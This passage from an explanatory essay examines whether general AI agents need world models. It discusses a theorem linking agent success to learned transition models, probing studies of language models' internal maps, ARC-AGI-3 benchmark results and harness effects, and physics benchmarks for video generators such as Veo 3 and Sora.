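Twenty pushes make a goal of depth 41, because each push adds two subgoals and the button adds one. For P = 0.1, the formula gives these limits on the error:

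| Goal depth n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Agent at least a tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.067 | 0.212 |
| 401 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| 4,001 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 401 has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 41. So even a poor long-range planner must have learned a lot about its environment, which fits Hassabis's emphasis on long horizons.

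Rare events are an exception. If the probability of a long slide were 0.01, the limit at depth 41 would be 0.022, more than twice that probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the definition while treating such a slide as impossible, even though it might be the event that matters for a robot handling real glasses.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, place no limit on what the transition probabilities could be. The agent needs to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. The probabilities themselves matter when a goal takes several steps. Suppose an agent can either take one action that works 70% of the time or take three steps in a row that each work 90% of the time. The three steps are the better choice, because all three will work 73% of the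 time (0.9³). If each worked 88% of the time, they would be the worse choice, at 68%. An agent that reliably gets such comparisons right must contain the probabilities in some form.

The researchers also tried their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as they increased the agent's training from 500 random steps to 10,000. The error fell even though the agent always failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Because this agent planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment shows that the extraction works but provides no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

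### How far the theorem reaches

Two of the conditions can be relaxed. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that the agent need only be good at goals with two alternatives, a far smaller set.

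The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the marked spot, and only its first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result can also fail if the goals refer only to things the agent can observe.

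Hassabis's student faces very different conditions. The student can't return to age 18 and take the degree another 20 times, the job market changes, and careers have deadlines. Richens and colleagues expect agents to face even greater demands in realistic environments, and they may well be right, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

The model that the theorem guarantees also need not capture causes, as the one Hassabis described was supposed to. Suppose that a glass and its saucer always move together when the robot pushes. The robot's hand may be moving the saucer, which carries the glass, or moving the glass, which drags the saucer. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which is true. It will need to know once somebody takes the saucer away. Two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt, had shown in 2024 that an agent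 able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Arguing that AGI needs a world model as Hassabis defined it therefore requires that earlier result as well, and the assumption that AGI must cope with new environments as well as new goals.

### Why the theorem cuts both ways

The theorem supports Hassabis's view that a general agent needs a world model, but not the view that developers must add one to a language model. The proof applies to any agent that meets the definition, including a language model that operates a computer or a robot. If such a system could achieve enough long goals, it would already contain a transition model, spread through its parameters rather than held in a separate module. A system without such a model would fail at some of those goals. The theorem doesn't show whether existing systems contain one.

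Someone who expects language models to reach AGI can therefore accept the whole proof. On their view, as developers train a model on longer and more varied tasks, it forms a world model because it can't do the tasks without one. Richens and colleagues suggest this may explain why foundation models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for.

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model in the weak sense that an outsider could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say this does not show that the agent uses those probabilities to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never simulate anything. Hassabis wanted a system that can run a model forward and look at the results, which is more than the theorem shows an agent must have.

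There may still be good reasons to build the model explicitly. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, argue that next-token training has no mechanism to keep a network's picture of the world consistent as events unfold, so any world model that forms by accident is likely to be fragile. A system with an explicit state can also catch its own errors by comparing its predictions with what it observes. This argument is about what training will probably produce, so it is compatible with a theorem about what success requires.

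Developers who accept the theorem have not settled on one design. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. The team trained language models to predict how software environments, such as a terminal or a phone's screen, would respond to an agent's actions. They used these models both as a separate simulator for training another agent and as the starting point for an agent that had learned prediction and action in one network. Both uses improved the agents' performance. The second use puts a world model inside a language model, much like the single converged system that Hassabis said DeepMind was planning.

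### The objection from model-free learning

Many successful agents have no explicit world model. In model-free learning, training makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward, and the agent never has to predict the next state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the classic defence of doing without models in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at a table does not need to store a description of it. In his view, intelligent behaviour can come from a tight loop of perceiving and acting.

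Richens and colleagues concede that results so far have largely favoured Brooks, since model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks, including controlling robots. They reply that "model-free" describes how an agent was trained, not what it learned. If a model-free agent can achieve varied goals over many steps, their theorem still applies to it. They also cite experiments that found signs of implicit world models, and even of planning, inside such agents. They argue that developers who don't build a world model still face the difficulty of learning one, so they might as well tackle it directly.

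The reply counters the claim that a fully general agent could lack a world model. It is still compatible with much of Brooks's position, because the theorem exempts agents that look only one step ahead, and a robot that keeps looking at the table can get surprisingly far one step at a time. The proof also depends on the robot having to press its button before it has seen any pushes. If it could practise first, it could start out ignorant and still choose well. Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn a good enough model beforehand, an agent will have to learn as it goes, at a speed limited by its environment.

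An agent therefore needs less of a model in advance when it can learn quickly and easily by trying. Twenty practice pushes with a plastic glass take a minute or two. A student choosing a degree can't practise, and has to wait about ten years to learn how the choice turned out.

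## Do large language models lack a world model?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues leaves open whether any existing language model contains a world model, and Hassabis thought in January 2026 that none had an adequate one. People who say that language models "lack" a world model may be making any of three claims. The first is that the networks represent nothing of the world and only track which words tend to go together. The second is that they represent pieces of the world that don't fit together. The third is that they can't use whatever they represent to work out what an action will do and plan accordingly. Researchers have tested all three claims, and refuting one doesn't refute the others.

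### Reading facts out of a network

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises using the preceding tokens. If a model has learned from text where cities are, the activations for the cities' names should contain that information.

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. The language model itself stays as it was. The simplest version is a linear probe. If each city's name produces 768 activations, a₁ to a₇₆₈, the researchers look for weights that bring

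w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₆₈a₇₆₈

as close as possible to the latitude of each city in a training set. They then try the same weights on other cities. That step is essential, because 768 adjustable weights could match the latitudes of 500 cities perfectly even if the activations were random numbers. The usual measure of success is R², which is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the probe does no better than giving the average latitude every time.

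In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to Meta's Llama 2 models. They recovered the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines in the same way. When plotted, the recovered coordinates form a recognisable map of the world.

Kenneth Li and colleagues had already tried something similar with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a line of discs trapped between two of the opponent's changes colour. They trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. Its predicted moves were almost always legal, and probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to change a disc on the represented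 board, the network's predicted moves changed to match the new board.

The last step matters because a probe alone shows only that information is present, and the network might never use it. The result also depends on what the researchers look for. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that probes on Othello-GPT gave different results when they looked for each disc's colour than when they looked for whether it belonged to the player about to move.

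Still, these experiments refute the claim that language models represent nothing of the world, and well-informed critics don't make that claim. Alaswad and colleagues, who argue that AGI needs explicit world models, accept that language models represent objects, spatial relations and some simple physical regularities, but doubt that they do so consistently.

### Directions without a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure the consistency of a world model. It tested whether a transformer could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone.

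Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions leading from one to the other. The researchers made three collections of routes. One contained the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another contained routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contained random wanderings. They trained separate networks on each collection, using the design of OpenAI's GPT-2.

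The networks performed very well by ordinary standards. They produced valid routes at least 96% of the time for pairs of points that were not in the training data, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations.

The researchers then relied on the fact that two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same continuations open to them, even if they arrived by different streets. A network with a coherent map should therefore treat them alike. The researchers also added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

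| Training routes | Next direction is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Treats two routes to the same state alike | Valid route, 1% detours | Valid route, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 directions. A 1% chance of a detour at each step would therefore affect about a third of rides (1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32), which is about the share that failed. On this rough calculation, the network could hardly ever recover from a single detour.

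Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The same tests exposed inconsistencies in general language models. The researchers gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, GPT-4's judgments about which further clues were allowed matched only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the figure is most useful as a warning that a model can score perfectly on a puzzle without understanding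 it consistently.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a well-known case of accurate prediction without the underlying law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also covers a glass falling off a table, about which Kepler's ellipses offer no help.

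Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999.

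The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They started with our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Force is a simple function of mass and distance, so a network that already represented them should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the network's answers followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the search on a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law for every sample, so it could have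 found the law if the network had been following it.

Three commercial language models did little better on a smaller version. For each of five solar systems, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and asked for the missing ones. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had plenty of physics in their training text. They apparently didn't recognise that the unlabelled numbers followed a law they could have stated. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about language models in December 2026.

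### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The taxi study includes an invented game that isolates the problem. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if its column has room left. A program that names a column at random will suggest a legal move for more than 99% of possible boards, even though it has no information about the board.

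Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has recovered all the rules of such a game if it identifies exactly the right set of possible next tokens after every legal sequence. The proof does not extend to a network that is almost always right, because the knowledge it lacks may matter only in the rare cases it gets wrong.

In Othello, too, two different boards can allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had recovered as much of the board as their original training task required, and greater accuracy would not have improved their performance on it.

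The orbit result turned out to have a more interesting explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that dividing space into bins had made geometry needlessly hard to learn. Each bin started out as its own list of random numbers, so neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. A linear probe on the trained network's representations of the bins recovered their positions with an R² of 0.86. This sounds respectable, but it implies a typical error of about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which would put a planet at the Sun's position out beyond Saturn. (The network presumably stored positions more precisely in some form that a linear probe can't read, or it could not have predicted orbits so well.)

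Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates instead of bins, and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could see and probed for two kinds of quantity:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
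| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a long memory had learned Kepler's account, apparently fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. The network with a short memory represented Newton's gravitational force. Kepler's account gave more accurate long-range predictions, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to 100 points less than a force calculated from two. Rewarding accurate prediction can therefore favour a model that leaves out the force.

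Liu and colleagues gave their network a lot of help in finding the force. Under Newton's law, two recent positions are enough to predict the next, so limiting the network to two supplied part of the answer. All their planets also orbited a star of the same mass, whereas the masses varied in the original study. They did establish that a network can have a coherent model of orbits that isn't the one researchers were testing for.

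The choice between the two models matters when planning an action. If a rocket pushed a planet into a new orbit, Newton's law would predict that orbit from the planet's new velocity, but an ellipse fitted to the planet's past 100 positions would still describe the old one. Testing the models on undisturbed orbits would not reveal this difference, however accurate their predictions were.

### How training affects coherence

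In both the taxi and Othello experiments, networks learned more of the structure from random behaviour than from sensible behaviour. The taxi network trained on random routes handled detours far better than the others. An Othello network trained on randomly generated games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Experts avoid most bad positions, so their games contain little about what happens in those positions. Ordinary text probably has the same weakness, since people seldom write about what would happen if someone did something that nobody would normally do.

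The training objective also affects a network's internal states. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the effect of next-token training. If two taxis have the same destination but one goes east next and the other north, next-token training tends to push the network's internal states for the two taxis apart. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead pulls those states together when the routes later meet.

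As a side effect, this can strengthen connections that never appear in the training data. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, the model also strengthened a connection from A to D. They reduced such connections by tying each forecast to the internal state that the network later reached. On street maps, they measured the similarity between internal states for the same position and destination, where 1 would mean that the states pointed in the same direction. It rose from 0.22 with next-token training to 0.38 with their method, so the states still differed rather a lot depending on the route taken.

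Many networks, including some that predict almost perfectly, therefore represent the world incoherently. Not all do, and better data or a different training objective can reduce the problem. It is safer to say that next-token training does not guarantee a consistent world model, and that accurate output does not prove a network has one.

### Predicting before acting

Language models may still have the information they need but be unable to plan with it. Alaswad and colleagues tested this with FLUX, a game they designed, whose rules they wrote in English. They converted the rules into a simulator and trained agents by reinforcement learning on the exact state of the game. These agents won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%.

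The comparison was uneven because the trained agents had practised the game. It is also questionable evidence that text is not enough, since the simulator came entirely from written rules. A language model that can program could write such a simulator and plan with it.

Simply asking a language model to look ahead doesn't work reliably. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of about 2 billion parameters to write out, before acting, what would probably happen. When they introduced this only in the last stages of training, the model learned to write convincing forecasts that were poorly connected to what happened next.

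They got better results by starting earlier. They took a large collection of records of agents at work and inserted summaries of what was about to happen, so that the model learned to predict consequences before it learned the format for reporting them. In a final stage, they also rewarded it for honest estimates of its chance of success. If the model gives a probability q, this part of the reward is

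I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An estimate of 0.8 earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. For a failed attempt, an estimate of 0.3 would have cost only 0.09. The resulting model beat versions with other training on search tasks and mathematics. A language model can evidently learn to predict before acting, although in a model this small the ability had to come from training designed for the purpose.

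*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its models predict how seven kinds of software environment will respond to an agent's actions. They fit the strict definition of a world model, except that their states and actions are text. The Qwen team trained them on more than 10 million records of real interactions. The models first learned how the environments behave, then learned to reason about the next state before predicting it, and were finally rewarded for accurate predictions.

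In one example, an agent runs a program and the model predicts the out-of-memory error. In another, the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone and the model writes the code for the checkout screen. The team can specify unusual conditions, such as a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. The model should then let a large download finish, report an error while the files unpack, and show a full disk if the agent checks.

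These models predicted the behaviour of real software more accurately than the leading general-purpose language models. Agents that practised in specially designed simulations also improved more than agents that practised only in real environments, partly because the simulations could include difficult cases that are otherwise rare. A language model can therefore be a useful world model for software. But software is an easy case, because its states are text or can easily be converted to text. For example, the model received phone screens as written descriptions of buttons and menus.

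### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests what a model can do in an unfamiliar environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark as a collection of small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan.

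The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from text would help little. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful behaviour. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

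Scores depend on how many actions a player uses. *Schema* (2026) sets out the formula. If a game has L levels and the player completes the first k of them, the score is

(1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + k × eₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

The efficiency for each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the player's, squared and capped at 1.15. The score also can't exceed the share of levels completed, with later levels counting for more. In a six-level game, a player that finishes only the first level, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, scores 0.25/21, or 1.2%. A player can therefore complete some levels and still score very low. A score of 100% requires finishing every level in about as few actions as a person playing for the first time.

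Humans can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of two models that were still scoring below 1%. It identifies three common failures, including "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model might correctly discover what a key did but still form the wrong idea of the game, the same incoherence found in the taxi networks.

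Part of the difficulty was in perceiving the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short strings of text, with the logic kept as close to the original as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and its median of 24 steps was almost the same as the human median of 23. The two versions didn't match exactly, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. But the result suggests that the model could discover unfamiliar rules and plan with them more easily when it didn't have to work out shapes and positions from a grid.

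The scores on the original games then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% on the organisation's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this score also needed the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quoting ARC Prize, gives 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on that setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

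| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra played and found that it described each game in a compact private shorthand, with logical rules for how things worked and a record of the current state. In one game it noted the level, the direction a central hub pointed and the lengths of several moving parts, and worked out which control changed which part. This is a world model in the strict sense, written in symbols and used for planning.

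The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it vindicating, as he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and that little is public about how the system works. Some sceptics may therefore decide that Astra is more than a language model. They could then still claim that language models can't do this, but the claim would be much less informative about the systems that companies are building.

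### What the setup contributes

A language model can't play a game by itself. It needs code, which Van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, to write the prompts, pass the model's actions to the environment, return the results and keep track of what has happened. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

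The difference is like that between a person who remembers the last hour of a game and one who has only a notepad. The second can still play well, but has to know in advance which details will matter. According to OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, ARC Prize uses a simple harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. Companies tune their harnesses to suit each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the standard setup, had finished Pokémon FireRed with a different harness that gave it only screen images.

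TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapted harness gives the model memory but not the rules or goal of any game, so the model still has to discover them.

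On this reading, the gap between the two setups reflects memory more than world models. Hassabis listed the two as separate problems in January, but observers of these games could easily confuse them, because a player that keeps forgetting what it has learned about a game will make the same mistakes as one that never learned it.

The high scores could partly reflect training on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models were effectively trained on its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours without being given it. Developers could similarly have generated thousands of games like the 25 public ones in ARC-AGI-3 and trained their models on them. But GPT-6 Astra's score came from a set of games that the organisers don't release, so it could not simply have memorised the solutions.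 Even if practice with similar games helped, the model still had to work out the new ones.

### What the games leave out

These results show that language models can now use what they represent to predict and plan in software and in unfamiliar games. They may still be unable to do so in the physical world, which these tests hardly cover.

ARC-AGI-3 includes gravity, momentum and bouncing, but only in forms that fit on a grid of coloured squares. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, because the designers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes. The player receives the exact colour of every cell, chooses from a handful of actions and, in some games, can undo a move. By contrast, a robot clearing a table has to estimate where the glass is from an imperfect image. It also has to decide how hard to push, and in which direction, before the glass reaches the edge.

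Many people have written that wet tables are slippery, but hardly anyone has recorded how far a half-full glass slides on one after a push of a given strength. A robot needs a close estimate of that distance, which a model might have to learn from video.

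## Do video generators understand physics?

At Davos, Hassabis treated the realism of Google's video generator Veo as a sign that it had learned some physics. He had explained the idea more fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025, where he said that predicting the next frames coherently was "a form of understanding", though not a deep philosophical one. He compared it to a child's grasp of physics rather than that of a PhD student who can unpack the equations. Early in his career, he had done the painstaking work of writing physics engines for games. Veo, by contrast, had apparently learned to show liquid squeezing out of a hydraulic press from YouTube videos alone.

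Hassabis also said that five or ten years earlier, he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. Veo led him to think that passive observation could be enough. He could be wrong if Veo produces convincing scenes but predicts real ones badly, or if it can predict what usually happens next but not what a different action would change.

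### From noise to video

Most video generators, including Veo, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a video. *PVBench* (2026) identifies flow matching as the dominant way to train them.

Software first compresses each training video into a smaller array of numbers that covers all its frames. The training program then mixes those numbers with noise. If x is the video, ε is the noise and t is the share of noise, the mixture is

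z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives z, t and usually a description of the scene. It predicts ε − x, the direction from the video to the noise, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

To make a new video, the program starts with an array of pure noise and changes it in small steps, each opposite to the direction the network predicts. If one number in the array starts at −0.4 and the network predicts a direction of −1.2, a backward step of size 0.25 gives −0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.1. Three more steps with the same prediction bring the number to 0.8. A decoder then turns the finished array into frames.

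In practice the network makes a new prediction at every step, because at the start many different videos could fit the description. Its best first prediction points towards their average, which would be a blur. As the noise decreases, fewer videos remain possible, so the layout and broad movements tend to settle before the fine detail.

This procedure never calculates a force. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes generated video as a sample from a learned distribution of possible futures, not the output of a physical model.

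The training can still teach physics. Suppose noise hides the middle of a clip in which a glass falls off a table onto the floor. The network can reduce its error by putting the glass where gravity would have put it. The training videos contain many falling objects that look different but accelerate in the same way, so learning the common pattern takes less capacity than memorising each clip.

Hassabis made a more general version of this argument to Fridman. He argued that nature is not random, so a network can find structure in natural scenes and doesn't need to consider every possible arrangement of pixels. He thought chaotic systems might be an exception, since tiny differences at the start lead to unrelated results. A shattering glass is partly chaotic, so nobody could predict where each shard will land, but a generator only has to scatter them plausibly.

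### What Veo 3 learned without being taught

The most direct support for Hassabis comes from his own laboratory. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 pictures with instructions, and it generated an eight-second video for each. They analysed 18,384 videos of tasks it had not been trained to do, which is what "zero-shot" means.

The researchers ran 62 of the tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 could show objects burning, floating, or falling more slowly because of air resistance, and a pile of objects being taken apart in a physically plausible order. The researchers counted any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, which is a generous standard. They also listed tasks that Veo 3 failed, such as showing how to fold laundry and planning a sofa's route through a small door.

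They measured seven other tasks more carefully. These are some of the results:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the edges in a picture (best of ten attempts) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Separating the objects in a picture (best of ten) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image generator Nano Banana |
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze within ten attempts | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing an analogy that involves reflection or rotation | below 33% | 33% for guessing |

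None of the seven tasks tested physics, which the researchers left to existing benchmarks.

The maze result is impressive for a system that makes films, but a maze counts as solved if any of ten videos solves it. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of one in seven per attempt would produce about the same figure. Repeated attempts help with mazes because a program can check whether each path crosses a wall. A robot with ten different predictions of how a glass will fall can't pick the right one unless it already has an accurate model of how glasses fall.

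A language model may also account for some of Veo's success. Google's software uses one to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check other tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own. It could not reliably solve the mazes, a robot navigation task or the symmetry puzzles, so Veo probably contributed to solving those.

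Veo also separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one. The researchers suggest this may be because film-makers often use green screens. A network trained on footage learns the habits of film crews along with the behaviour of objects, and its training doesn't require it to distinguish the two.

### Looking right and predicting correctly

A glass that falls from a table 75 cm high reaches the floor in √(2 × 0.75 / 9.8) = 0.39 seconds, or about nine frames at 24 frames per second. If a video generator takes 12 frames to show the fall, it lasts half a second, as it would if gravity were 6 m/s² instead of 9.8. Many viewers wouldn't notice. But a robot that relied on the video would predict that the glass was still 29 cm above the floor at the moment it actually hit.

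A test of prediction therefore needs to compare the video with something other than a viewer's impression. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called Physics-IQ from footage of real experiments. They filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

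Software then finds where things move in the real and generated videos and calculates

overlap = area with movement in both / area with movement in either

If the real and generated falls each cover 100 small squares of the picture and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60 divided by the 140 squares covered in total, or 0.43. Other measures account for when the movement happens, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match.

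A real experiment never repeats exactly, so the researchers counted the overlap between two real takes as 100%. That overlap averaged 0.68, so a model with an overlap of 0.43 would score 63% on this measure.

Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models tested, with 29.5% overall. It generates video much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10%, although its videos looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos, it identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

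Sora probably models physics better than its score suggests. It often cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the benchmark penalises that heavily. Other errors are harder to attribute to the scoring. When a burning match went into a glass of water, the generator Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear from nowhere and had the match light it, which is physically impossible even though every frame looked good. Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green.

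Motamed and colleagues concluded that realism and physical understanding were unrelated. That is a little too strong for a comparison of eight models, in which even a correlation of 0.46 was not statistically significant. Sora shows that a realistic video can be a poor prediction, but eight models are too few to establish whether realism and physical understanding tend to improve together.

### Newer scores

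Physics-IQ scores have risen a lot since then. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports a record of 62.6 on the original scale. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues set it by steering a video generator with Meta's V-JEPA 2, a separate world model. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate pixels, which LeCun considers the wrong thing to predict. It helped to identify which predictions were plausible, which the robot with ten predictions had no way to do.

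Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected both, changed the scoring so that each video counted equally, and tested six newer models:

| Model | Corrected score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (Tencent) | 33.4 |
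| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano (Nvidia) | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 26.5 |
| P-Video (Pruna AI) | 25.3 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the record of 62.6, because the prompts, reference videos and formula all changed. Published scores can also go out of date quickly. With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 got 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. The researchers repeated the test to make sure the fall was real.

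Comparing a generated video with a film can also penalize a model for showing an outcome that is physically possible but differs from the one filmed. Another AI model can instead judge whether the video obeys physics, but AI judges are unreliable. In one test, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 64.6% of the physics questions about videos, compared with 88.4% of the questions about objects.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements to test whether generated videos follow physical laws. A ball thrown at 45° with speed v rises to a height of v²/4g and lands v²/g away, so the height should be a quarter of the distance at any speed. Software can measure both in pixels. The benchmark has 40 such tasks, which also cover pendulums, melting ice, reflections and magnets. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 in October 2026.

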